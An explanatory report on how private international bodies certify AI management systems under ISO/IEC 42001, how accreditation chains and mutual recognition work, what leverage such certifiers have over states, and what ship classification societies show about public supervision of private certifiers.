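# International private bodies that certify AI safety, and how states can hold them to account

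## What a private certifier does, and what accountability to states means

A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that something meets a specified standard. Private organisations certify ships, forests, food and factories, and in the last few years they have begun to certify artificial intelligence. A private certifier of AI safety inspects an AI developer or system, then issues or refuses a certificate, which it may later withdraw. It has no legal power over anyone, but its certificates become influential when buyers or governments rely on them. A government that relies on them has handed a private body some of the work of regulation, often without much say over how the body does it. This raises the questions of how these bodies come to shape national rules and what would make them answerable to the states concerned.

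Demand for AI certificates exists partly because public rules have been slow to arrive. The European Union passed a binding AI law, then postponed some of its most demanding duties to 2027 and 2028. Britain relies on its existing regulators, and the United States on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes companies turning to private standards in the meantime because a certificate reassures corporate customers. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) class certification as soft law, along with codes of conduct and statements of principle, as opposed to the hard law made by legislatures and executives. They add that firms often cannot tell which of the many standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance.

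### The four roles

A standard-setter writes the requirements that others use to judge a product, firm or country. A certifier inspects the product, firm or country and decides whether to certify it. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. A public regulator is a state authority with legal power to make or enforce rules, and it may have no role in the certification.

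*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the certifier from the assessor, which does the inspecting and in some schemes is a separate firm. It also names the applicant, who wants the certificate, and the audience, who will act on it. An applicant that certifies itself has a conflict of interest. Using a third party reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since the applicant usually pays the certifier and can choose a different one next time. The audience also matters, because a certificate that is only a commercial signal when customers alone read it starts to function like law when a regulator uses it.

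### One certificate, from the standard to the border

BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) announced on 21 May 2026 that a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector had gained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, published that standard in December 2023 through their joint committee on AI. An organisation that wants the certificate must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. CEPA points out that ISO does not inspect organisations or award certificates itself. Private certifiers such as BSI (the British Standards Institution) do that. The two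 roles overlap at BSI, because the BSI group is also Britain's national standards body and a member of ISO.

BSI must itself follow rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds requirements for AI, meant to support the competence, consistency and reliability of the auditors. One clause bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board for certifiers. The clause does not restrict the audit fee, so the certifier still depends financially on the firm it judges.

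Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its approach. During its pilot, UKAS carried out witnessed assessments, in which the accreditor watches the certifier conduct a real audit, in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers made up the first group, with twelve more to follow. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it had won accreditation from UKAS in addition to its Dutch counterpart, RvA, though CEPA dates the British accreditation to January 2026. BSI added accreditation from the American body, ANAB, in March 2026 (BSI 2026). Firms can still sell AI audits without any accreditation. BSI's 2025 release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers.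 The concern is fair, but raising it also helps BSI advertise its services.

An accreditation body's approval carries weight mainly in its own country. To make it count abroad, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equal. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members accredit certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run these agreements. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) reports that a single successor, Global ACI, took over on 1 January 2026. It runs one Multilateral Recognition Arrangement in place of the earlier two. Existing accreditations carry over, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* says the old marks will end no earlier than 1 January 2029.

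APAC, the regional cooperation of accreditation bodies in Asia and the Pacific, sends trained evaluators to each signatory of its recognition arrangement at least once every four years to check that body against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Each signatory must treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own and accept the certifiers they accredit on the same terms as those it accredits itself. If APAC suspends a signatory, that signatory's accreditations lose recognition under the arrangement.

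It is less clear how widely this system recognises ISO/IEC 42001. IAF distinguished "equally reliable" certificates, whose issuers all follow the same rules for certifiers, from "equivalent" ones, whose holders also meet the same standard. The legacy list on IAF's site gives "equivalent" status to the standards for quality, environmental management and information security, but omits ISO/IEC 42001. APAC does list AI management systems. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) describes the principle behind the arrangement as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". BSI nevertheless obtained three accreditations for one standard. This may be because customers like to see an accreditor they know, or because acceptance is less consistent than the principle implies.

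Accreditation bodies sign the mutual recognition arrangement, and states are not parties to it. In its form in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026), Lithuania's agency promises to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability". According to DAkkS (2026), the German accreditation body, certificates gain mutual recognition only if a member state of the World Trade Organization refers to the arrangement in law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. Every step from the standard to the border is therefore private, and a state decides at the end whether to give the result any legal weight.

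### What a certificate does and does not assert about safety

In certifying Accelleo, BSI vouched for how the company is run, not for any model. CEPA likewise points out that the certificates held by OpenAI and Anthropic do not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A company can also seek a certificate for only part of its AI operations, as Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft have done, so readers have to check the stated scope to see which operations are covered.

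An AI management certificate can still be informative. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for properties that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tests before release. An auditor with access to the company's records can at least examine them. The same paper cites studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, in which certification was correlated with real environmental management practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. But well-run firms may be more likely to apply, so these correlations are only weak evidence that an AI management certificate makes AI safer.

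Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways in which certification fails. A firm may hold a certificate without following the practices it certifies, or it may meet every requirement without achieving the intended good, because the standard required the wrong things. Management certificates seem especially exposed to the second failure. If no rule sets how much risk is too much, a developer could assess a risk, document it, assign it to a named manager and still release the model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) found that early drafts of AI management standards either deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" open or defined it in detail that might not match what governments and societies want. Its working group concluded that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle such aims and that governments have to take the lead. If that is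 right, a private body can check whether developers stay below a limit, but it needs outside authority to choose the limit.

A certificate for a product or a model states that a particular version met a set threshold under particular tests. New York City requires a similar check for hiring software. According to Faveri and colleagues, the city's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has undergone an independent bias audit within a year of its use. A product certificate gives more information about the system than a management certificate does, but it covers only the properties that were tested. A new version may behave differently, and so may the same model in a new setting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns that when a developer connects a model to tools and lets it act as an agent, risks can appear that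 tests of the model alone would miss. A certificate would therefore need to include a date, a version number and a description of the permitted use.

Jurisdictional certification, the certification of a country's system of regulation, is further still from the model. The certifier would state that a country has the laws, regulator and enforcement that an international standard requires. This would not directly establish anything about any one developer there, just as a country with a good food inspectorate can still have a filthy kitchen. The idea is attractive because the state itself is the applicant, which would give a body with no legal power over the state leverage to make it change its rules. A similar process exists on a smaller scale in the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies, in which foreign colleagues judge a national institution and can suspend it.

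### What makes a body private and international

An international private body differs from a treaty organisation in its legal form, membership and funding. It exists under the private law of some country, as an association, foundation or company. Its members are organisations or individuals rather than states. Its money comes from fees, sales or donations, whereas a treaty organisation can call on contributions that governments owe it. It is international because its members or its work span borders.

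Global ACI illustrates the formal structure of such a body. It was registered under New Zealand's Incorporated Societies Act on 6 December 2024 and had 159 members by October 2025, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. IAF's *How is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated structured?* (2025) explains that a general assembly of all members takes strategic decisions and an executive committee of elected representatives oversees daily business.

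A treaty organisation rests on an agreement between governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, has an assembly of 193 states and a council of 36, so a government that dislikes a proposed rule can argue against it there. A hybrid such as the World Anti-Doping Agency, a Swiss foundation, keeps the private legal form but reserves seats for governments.

In practice, public agencies can belong to a private body. Singapore's public accreditation council is a full member of the private society in New Zealand (SAC, 2026), and in Germany the federal economics ministry decides whether DAkkS may join. But these agencies join as accreditors, and whichever ministry is concerned with AI has no seat.

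### Accountability as four questions

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. People use the word loosely, and a body may call itself accountable just because it publishes its minutes or invites comments. That claim is harder to make if the body must answer four questions: to whom does it answer, for what, by what procedure, and with what consequence? For the chain behind the Accelleo certificate, the answers are roughly as follows.

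| Who answers | To whom | For what | By what procedure | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelleo | BSI | Managing its AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | Audit | Refusal or withdrawal of the certificate |
| BSI | UKAS and other accreditation bodies | Competence, impartiality, consistency | Document review, witnessed audits | Refusal or loss of accreditation |
| Accreditation bodies | Their foreign peers | Conformity with ISO/IEC 17011 | Peer evaluation | Suspension from the arrangement |
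| Global ACI | Its members; New Zealand's authorities | Its constitution; the law on societies | Votes in the assembly; legal proceedings | Loss of office; sanctions under that law |

In every link, one party can judge another, which can lose something as a result. But the host country is the only state in the table, and no entry in the third column concerns harm to people from a certified company's AI.

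Private bodies are accountable mostly to their members, who can vote the leadership out. In this case most members are in the accreditation business, and they naturally judge success by whether certificates are accepted and trade flows. Clients can take their fees to another certifier, but they are more likely to leave over an audit that was too strict than over one that was too lax. The host country's courts and legislature control the body's legal existence, but the country will tend to use that power for its own ends, and a law on incorporated societies mainly regulates how those societies are run. Another state whose hospitals depend on a certified system would struggle to get much help from such a law.

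All these differ from accountability to affected states, which for AI could mean every state where people use the certified system. Such a state may have no member in the society, no certifier in its territory and no contract with anyone in the chain. It can impose a real consequence by refusing to give the certificates legal weight, but doing so gets it no explanation, and it still has no way to correct a bad standard.

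A dispute over Global ACI's constitution shows what it takes to get more accountability. European accreditation bodies voted in September 2025 for their regional association to join. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Result of the EA extraordinary General Assembly* (2025) records their request that no member should have to implement requirements that contravene national or regional law. DAkkS sent a letter of intent but held back from full membership until Global ACI had met the conditions. By spring 2026 a revised text was before the members, with a vote set for 18 June. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) summarises its two main points, which are that national law takes precedence over the society's requirements and that the society must not enter into market competition. The Europeans got this far because they could withhold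 the membership of a large bloc. The same request from a small country that only imports certified systems would have had much less effect.

In autumn 2026 no private international body appears to certify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, with effect in national law. ISO/IEC 42001 has the widest reach, but its certificates are voluntary and concern management. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, published a standard in July 2026 that comes closer to legal force. It is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply. But it too deals with quality controls, and CEPA describes it as a standard for providers of high-risk applications. The notified bodies, the certifiers that EU member states designate, also work in that field. Public authorities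 have not made up for this lack. The World Internet Conference assessed the arrangements of 24 countries as of 31 August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

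## Theory: how a body without legal power can change national rules

A private certifier has no legal power, so it can affect national law only through governments' own decisions. Most theory about how private bodies influence those decisions comes from research on labour conditions, the environment and product standards.

### Where private authority comes from

Abbott and Snidal introduced a triangular map of private and public rules for business in *The Governance Triangle* (2009) and developed it further in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010). States, firms and civil groups are at the corners. Each scheme is a point on the map, and the larger a group's share in governing the scheme, the closer the point is to that group's corner. "Civil groups" covers every private actor except the firms that a scheme regulates, including campaigners, trade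 unions and ethical investors. The triangle has seven zones: one for each group alone, one for each pair, and one in the middle for all three. Responsible Care, a code that the chemical industry adopted in 1987 after the Bhopal disaster, is in the zone for firms alone. The Fair Labor Association, which deals with working conditions in clothing factories, is in the zone for firms and civil groups. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds is in the middle zone.

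Before 1985, states and treaty organisations did almost all the regulating in these fields. Companies and campaigners began writing their own codes in large numbers from the mid-1980s, and joint schemes followed. Abbott and Snidal call such rules voluntary only in the sense that no law requires them. Pressure from customers, campaigners or trade associations often makes them mandatory in practice.

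The triangle covers only schemes that regulate firms directly, so it excludes treaties and would also exclude jurisdictional certification, which targets states. The triangle helps identify who governs a certifier, but it doesn't explain why a state would give way to one.

How a private body got its authority partly explains how it can change national rules. Jessica Green, in *Rethinking Private Authority*, distinguishes delegated authority, which states hand to a private body, from entrepreneurial authority, which a body builds for itself by writing rules and persuading others to adopt them. She found that delegation played a small but consistent role in environmental treaties of the past fifty years, mostly in carrying them out. Entrepreneurial authority can spread without any treaty. Green's example, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, is a greenhouse gas accounting method that non-governmental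 organisations created. By the time she wrote, over 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies were reporting their emissions using private standards. The distinction matters for accountability because a state can take back only the authority that it delegated.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, whereas most earlier work included only the regulator and the target. A regulator turns to an intermediary for something it lacks, such as staff in the field, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has a limited number of inspectors for food imports, so it enlists bodies that accredit private auditors. An intermediary can also have both delegated authority and authority of its own. Credit rating agencies have their own authority as experts,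 and when regulators use ratings in rules on bank capital, these private opinions can acquire the force of law.

In these examples the state is the regulator, but when a private body gets a country to change its law, the state is the target. The rules then come from a private standard-setter or from other states, the certifier checks the country against them, and buyers or foreign governments act on the result. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress how intermediaries are selected and by whom. This seems especially important when the target is a state, because a country that could choose who assesses its laws would have an incentive to choose a lenient assessor.

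### Three sources of leverage

A body without legal power has leverage over a state if it can influence something the state would lose by refusing to comply, such as access to a market, the award of something the state wants, or the good opinion of others.

Certification gives a certifier leverage when entry to a market depends on the certificate, as it does with ship classification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries meet minimum standards for overseeing AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. States would set up this organisation, so it would not be private, but a private certifier could use the same mechanism. In either case the certifier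 only issues a judgment, and it has leverage only as long as customs officers and buyers act on that judgment.

Abbott and Snidal report a view that World Trade Organization rules limit how far a government can set standards for how imported goods are produced, as opposed to the characteristics of the goods themselves. The rules constrain private standards less, which has encouraged people to create them. An import ban that depended on how another country supervises its AI developers could conflict with those limits, but a private buyer's insistence on a certificate probably would not.

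A private body can gain leverage over states by awarding something they want, such as the right to host an event. FIFA, football's governing body, is a Swiss association of 211 national associations, and it stages the World Cup. A government that hopes to host the tournament, or just wants its national team to play, has a reason to accept FIFA's terms. Anti-doping sanctions also rely on the wish to take part in international sport. An AI body would need something comparable to award. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation, or a separate one, should share safe AI technology between countries, and access to that technology might be a strong enough incentive.

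A body gains leverage over a state when others accept its judgment as legitimate, because a state that rejects that judgment then has to justify itself to them. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) attributes about 80 per cent of international product standards to ISO and IEC. A World Trade Organization agreement strengthens the two bodies' position by requiring member states to base rules that affect market access on international standards whenever possible.

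A country that sets its own standard may have to defend the choice. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a design standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. The American and European governments began a dispute under the trade rules of the time. The association withdrew the standard during the first consultations, but by then the season's sales were effectively over.

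Legitimacy gives a body less dependable leverage than a closed market does, because different audiences grant it on different grounds. Abbott and Snidal point out that a scheme may gain authority with business and lose it with everyone else, or the reverse. Developers might praise an AI certifier as practical while campaigners dismissed it for the same reason, and a government could then ignore its decisions with few consequences.

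### When a state gives way

For all three sources, a state changes its law when *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of exclusion if it refuses, *V* is what it would lose if excluded, and *C* is what it would lose by changing the law, including politically. This assumes that changing the law removes the risk of exclusion and that the government compares expected losses.

A hypothetical country has companies that sell AI services abroad. Exclusion would cost it $4 billion over five years, net of what its companies could sell elsewhere. The government puts the chance of exclusion at 30 per cent, so refusing to change the law has an expected cost of $1.2 billion. A new law, with a regulator to enforce it, would cost $0.8 billion. The government therefore changes the law, and would do so at any chance of exclusion above 20 per cent (*C* divided by *V*, or 0.8/4). The table changes one number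 at a time, and all the figures are invented.

| Case | *p* | *V* ($bn) | *p* × *V* ($bn) | *C* ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.8 | Changes the law |
| Half the market accepts a rival certifier | 30% | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.8 | Keeps the old law |
| Large home market | 30% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | Keeps the old law |
| Importing states rarely enforce the ban | 10% | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 | Keeps the old law |

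A laxer rival certifier reduces *V*, because exclusion by the first certifier no longer closes the markets that accept the rival. Rivals are common. Abbott and Snidal name eleven schemes on child labour in clothing production alone, from an Indian statute to the codes of clothing companies.

A large home market also reduces *V*, since companies that lose foreign customers can still sell to domestic ones. It may also reduce *p* if foreign buyers depend on the country's products. This is a problem for AI certification, because the leading research is concentrated in a few states, and those are the states a certifier would most need to influence. But a large market doesn't fully protect a country from outside pressure. Büthe and Mattli observe that India and Brazil increasingly use international standards in their regulations, which effectively forces American firms to meet those standards to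 sell there.

Importing states may fail to enforce a ban because it harms them too, and each would prefer the others to bear that harm. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that went on trading freely with uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the ban only by coordinating with each other. They also suggest that the scheme could start with a small group of states. With the invented figures, the ban would have to cover more than two-thirds of the country's foreign market before the country gained from changing its law. A small founding group might therefore influence only the countries that sell mostly to its members.

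The country under assessment can also pass a law and not enforce it. Suppose that passing the law costs $0.1 billion and enforcing it costs another $0.7 billion. Suppose too that the certifier reads statutes more carefully than it inspects regulators, so a country with an unenforced law faces only a 10 per cent chance of exclusion. Doing nothing still has an expected cost of $1.2 billion, and full compliance costs $0.8 billion. The unenforced law has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, made up of $0.1 billion to pass it and an expected loss of $0.4 billion from exclusion. The government will choose that option unless the chance of exclusion for failing to enforce the law rises above 17.5 per cent. A certifier that cannot inspect enforcement may therefore change the text of national laws without changing much else.

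Sometimes *C* is so large that no plausible threat outweighs it. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs and sockets, which still differ between countries with the same household voltage, although some designs are less safe than they could be. A common standard would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually the replacement of every wall outlet in many countries. This suggests that an AI certifier would have the most leverage early, before countries have built regulators and industries around different rules.

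The inequality leaves out some politics. Exporters would bear most of the loss from exclusion, while the ministry and the firms under the new law would bear the cost of change, so the outcome depends partly on which of them the government listens to. The chance of exclusion also depends on the body's own interests. A certifier that excludes a client loses that client's fees, so the threat is less credible when the client is large. An event organiser with several keen bidders can easily turn one away, but it presumably has less leverage once it has awarded the event and would have to move it. When a body's influence rests on legitimacy, there may be no single act of exclusion, only many small losses of trust that a government would struggle to add up.

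### Who writes the standard

Leverage pushes countries towards whatever the standard requires, so influence over its content is valuable. Büthe and Mattli studied who has that influence in ISO and IEC by surveying standards experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. Ninety-three per cent of the European respondents wanted standards to be developed first and foremost at the international level, against 52 per cent of the Americans. American firms also found more often than European firms that the first proposal for an international standard differed from what they already did. If influence followed state power, American and European firms should have been about equally content.

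Büthe and Mattli explain this by the fit between domestic and international institutions, which they call institutional complementarity. A European country usually has one national standards body with a hierarchy like ISO's. It passes news to firms and combines their views into a single national position. The United States has several hundred competing standards bodies, which treat news about international proposals as a membership benefit. The public enquiry is the last stage at which a firm can affect the text. By then, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a forthcoming standard that concerned them, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. Firms that get involved late are at a disadvantage because the committees do not reopen settled points unless the members reject the whole draft.

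Governments were not much of a substitute. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic seldom asked them to intervene, and a committee can overrule an objection made without a technical reason. The survey is old and covered industries such as chemicals and steel, so the percentages may not carry over to AI, but the mechanism seems more likely to. A state that wants to influence what an AI certifier requires would need experts in the committee from the first proposal. Poorer states would find this difficult, since expertise, time and travel cost money, and the rule of one vote per country applies only in the final stages.

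### Why leverage and accountability can conflict

States can apply the same inequality to the certifier. A private body complies with a government's demand when the chance that the government withdraws its recognition, multiplied by the value of that recognition to the body, exceeds what the body would lose by complying. If fifty countries rely on its certificates, losing one country's recognition hardly matters. Because the inequality does not depend on whether a demand is justified, the body can then refuse a government that wants to know why a certified system harmed its citizens as easily as one that wants a favourable verdict for a domestic developer.

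Similarly, in football, *Private order building* (Hock and Gomtsian, 2018) attributes much of FIFA's success to states, which granted it regulatory privileges and mostly stayed out of its affairs. According to *Between the Green Pitch and the Red Tape*, by Gomtsian, Balvert and colleagues, clubs and prominent players gained from having one set of rules across borders instead of a patchwork of national laws. Less well-known players might have done better under ordinary state law, but the established arrangement discouraged anyone from leaving. The features that kept governments at a distance therefore also left these players with little protection from the state.

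Supporters of independence can argue that private associations are close to the people they regulate, which helps them write specialised rules and settle disputes quickly. Independence also limits what governments can do with a certifier. A government might press one to fail a foreign competitor on a safety pretext, much as the ski standard kept out foreign skis. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier developers' technology, or for political ends outside its mandate. Developers who expected this would presumably show inspectors as little as they could. A country would also have little reason to accept a verdict on its laws from a body that a rival state controlled.

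The argument for public control begins with the fact that a rule can suit every member of an association and still harm outsiders, as a cartel's rules do. Powerful groups may also take over an association from within. Hock and Gomtsian observe that private orders generally lack the checks and balances that democratic states use to tackle corruption. Most people on standards committees come from industry, because their employers can pay for their time, and Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. Voters also cannot remove the board of a foreign association that tolerates too much risk from frontier models, as they could a government.

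Hock and Gomtsian want states to treat a private order roughly as civil society treats a state, leaving it alone most of the time and intervening when one group has gained too much power. They acknowledge that one intervention could open the way to larger ones that destroy the private order and its advantages. Abbott and Snidal favour a more active role that they call orchestration, in which governments convene, support and steer private schemes without running them. They think there is far too little of it internationally. Under orchestration, a government could withdraw support such as its endorsement or funding, but the certifier would still reach its own verdicts.

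This division of labour addresses some of both sides' worries, because governments could set a limit on risk without deciding who had met it. But the division could still be undermined, because whoever controls a certifier's budget or appointments can influence its verdicts without looking at a case. Joint control by many states would make it harder for any one state to do this.

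## Case histories of certification: ships and forests

States and private bodies already share the work of regulating merchant shipping. Governments agree on safety rules through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, and private classification societies inspect most ships to see whether they comply. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) counts more than 50 of these societies worldwide, and the European Union recognises eleven of them.

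### From insurers to states

In 1760 underwriters who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London founded what became Lloyd's Register, because none of them could examine every ship he insured. Surveyors graded each hull and its equipment, and underwriters used the grades to help set premiums. Bureau Veritas began in Antwerp in 1828 for a similar purpose. During the nineteenth century the societies moved from grading ships to writing rules for building them.

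Governments came to rely on classification societies largely because the societies already had surveyors in the main ports. When Britain made load lines (the marks that limit how deep a laden ship may sit in the water) compulsory in 1890, it let societies assign them. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, now allows the country that registers a ship, known as the flag state, to delegate surveys to an organisation it recognises. The treaty also requires ships to meet a recognised society's structural rules, so private rules have become part of an obligation under international law.

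In Green's terms, the societies had entrepreneurial authority first and delegated authority later. A flag state can legally take back the authority it delegated, but it would then need its own surveyors wherever its ships trade. Under SOLAS, the flag state must still guarantee that surveys are complete and efficient, whoever does them. A small registry with few technical staff may struggle to check that they are.

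### What a ship loses without a certificate

According to the European Commission (2005), a society's rules cover a ship's structure, machinery and equipment and some aspects of its operation. The society approves the plans, sends surveyors to follow construction, and issues a class certificate if the ship meets its rules. Surveyors return every year and carry out a fuller survey about every five years. If they find a defect, they can set a deadline for the repair, and the society can suspend the ship's class if the owner misses it. The society may also inspect the ship against the treaties and issue the required certificates on the flag state's behalf, so the same organisation can set standards for a ship, certify it and act for the state.

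A ship that loses its class soon has trouble trading. Standard hull insurance ends when class lapses unless the insurer agrees otherwise, and the mutual associations that insure shipowners against third-party claims generally require class too. The flag state may refuse to keep the ship on its register, and ports can detain a ship without valid certificates.

Port authorities can also refuse entry. In Europe and Canada they coordinate inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 45 bans between 2023 and 2025. Thirty-three were for repeated detentions, eleven for failing to call at the agreed repair yard, and one for sailing in defiance of a detention.

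These inspections give port states leverage over flag states as well as shipowners. The Paris MoU places flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors detain their ships. Norway, on the white list, had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections over the three years, while Cameroon, on the black list, had 44 in 138. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has shown that it underwent an IMO audit. A registry that wants to attract shipowners therefore has a commercial reason to accept an outside audit. Trager and colleagues used the IMO as one model for certifying how countries regulate AI. But the pressure on flag states comes mainly from public port authorities, not from the classification societies.

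### Public supervision of the societies

An IMO code for recognised organisations has been mandatory under the main treaties since 2015. It sets minimum requirements for the independence and competence of classification societies and for how flag states supervise them. Flag states, which compete with one another for ships, are largely responsible for enforcing the code.

The EU built a stricter system after the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* spilled oil in 1999 and 2002. The spills also led to litigation over the societies that had classed the ships. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* and the accompanying Directive 2009/15 allow member states to delegate this work only to societies that the European Commission recognises. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognised society, and it may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The Commission must assess each society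 at least every two years.

The regulation bars a society from using a confidentiality clause to withhold information that the Commission's inspectors need, and requires its contracts to make certificates conditional on the shipowner letting the inspectors aboard. This applies whatever flag the ship flies, so the EU can examine a society's work on ships registered outside the EU. A similar clause in an AI certifier's contracts with developers would let a public regulator examine the certifier's work without first negotiating with each developer.

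Another provision addresses shipowners who change societies to avoid repairs. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete file, including a record of any overdue surveys and repairs. The new society cannot issue certificates until these are done. Owners remain free to choose their certifier, but they gain less from finding a lenient one.

If a society does not meet its obligations, the Commission can order it to correct the problem by a deadline. It can also impose fines and periodic penalties, up to a combined 5 per cent of the society's average annual turnover from the relevant work over the previous three years. As a last resort, it must withdraw recognition from a society whose repeated and serious failures pose an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. It must do the same if a society obstructs an assessment, does not pay a fine, or tries to insure itself against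 one. The society can put its case first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The smaller penalties are important because a regulator could be reluctant to withdraw recognition from a large society when many shipowners would need another one at once.

The Commission had used none of these formal powers by February 2016, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016). Between June 2009 and the end of 2014, EMSA had made 111 visits on its behalf: 31 to head offices, 66 to branch offices and 14 to ships. One society had repeatedly failed to apply a treaty requirement on ship construction, and the Commission traced the problem to the way the society updated its rules. The society changed its procedures and began re-inspecting ships that the error might have affected. The Commission credits such corrections to the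 societies' professionalism. The threat of fines may also have encouraged cooperation, but the record would look the same if the Commission had simply been unwilling to punish anyone.

Two societies' limited recognitions had nevertheless expired without renewal, RINAVE's in 2008 and the Hellenic Register of Shipping's in 2010. An expiry date may be easier for a regulator to use than a power of withdrawal, since the certifier has to earn an extension.

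Member states contributed less to this supervision. The directive requires them to monitor their societies every two years, but the quality of their reports varied widely. By 2016 the Commission had no record of any member state suspending a society, or reporting a seriously dangerous ship or a particularly negligent society after a port inspection.

EMSA's *Chronological list of inspections of Recognised Organisations* (2026) records 19 inspections in 2025, only three of them aboard ships. The EU therefore mostly examines how a classification society works and leaves inspecting the ships to the society. This takes few people; EMSA had nine full-time inspectors for it in 2016. It also takes cooperation across borders, because about half of the recognised societies had their headquarters outside the EU. EMSA last inspected the Russian register in February 2022, the month Russia invaded Ukraine,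 and its list shows no final report from that visit.

### What port inspections reveal about the societies

Port inspections provide a separate check, because the inspectors work for neither the society nor the shipowner. Paris MoU authorities carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18 per cent, up from 3.81 per cent in 2023. Inspectors also decide whether a society was responsible for a defect serious enough to justify detention. The counts for individual societies suggest that inspectors held a society responsible in roughly one detention in seven.

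The Paris MoU grades societies on three years of these detentions. The Tokyo MOU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* does the same for the Asia-Pacific region. The table shows the detentions attributed to each society from 2023 to 2025, out of all inspections of ships it had certified.

| Society | Paris MoU | Grade | Tokyo MOU | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 5 of 6,270 (0.08%) | High | 10 of 13,009 (0.08%) | High |
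| DNV | 26 of 18,350 (0.14%) | High | 29 of 22,513 (0.13%) | High |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 3 of 559 (0.5%) | High | 5 of 264 (1.9%) | Medium |
| Indian Register of Shipping | 4 of 259 (1.5%) | Medium | 5 of 594 (0.8%) | High |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 7 of 214 (3.3%) | Medium | 14 of 1,984 (0.7%) | High |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 11 of 273 (4.0%) | Low | Not listed | |

The grades allow for chance. For a society with *N* inspections, the Paris MoU calculates an upper and a lower limit on detentions:

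*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)))

Here *p* is the allowable detention rate, set at 2 per cent. For the Bulgarian Register's 273 inspections, this rate allows about 5.5 detentions, with limits of roughly 1 and 10 after rounding. The Register had 11, which is above the upper limit, so it receives a low grade. DNV had 26, far below its lower limit of 335.

A high grade is not very hard for a large society to earn, since the average detention rate in 2025 was 0.43 per cent. The Paris MoU rates eleven societies high and eighteen medium. Its low group consists of the Bulgarian Register, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping and a residual category called "other", which had 35 detentions in 342 inspections. A low detention rate doesn't prove that a society inspects well. Careful owners with newer ships may prefer the best-known societies, whose results would then look good partly because of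 their clients.

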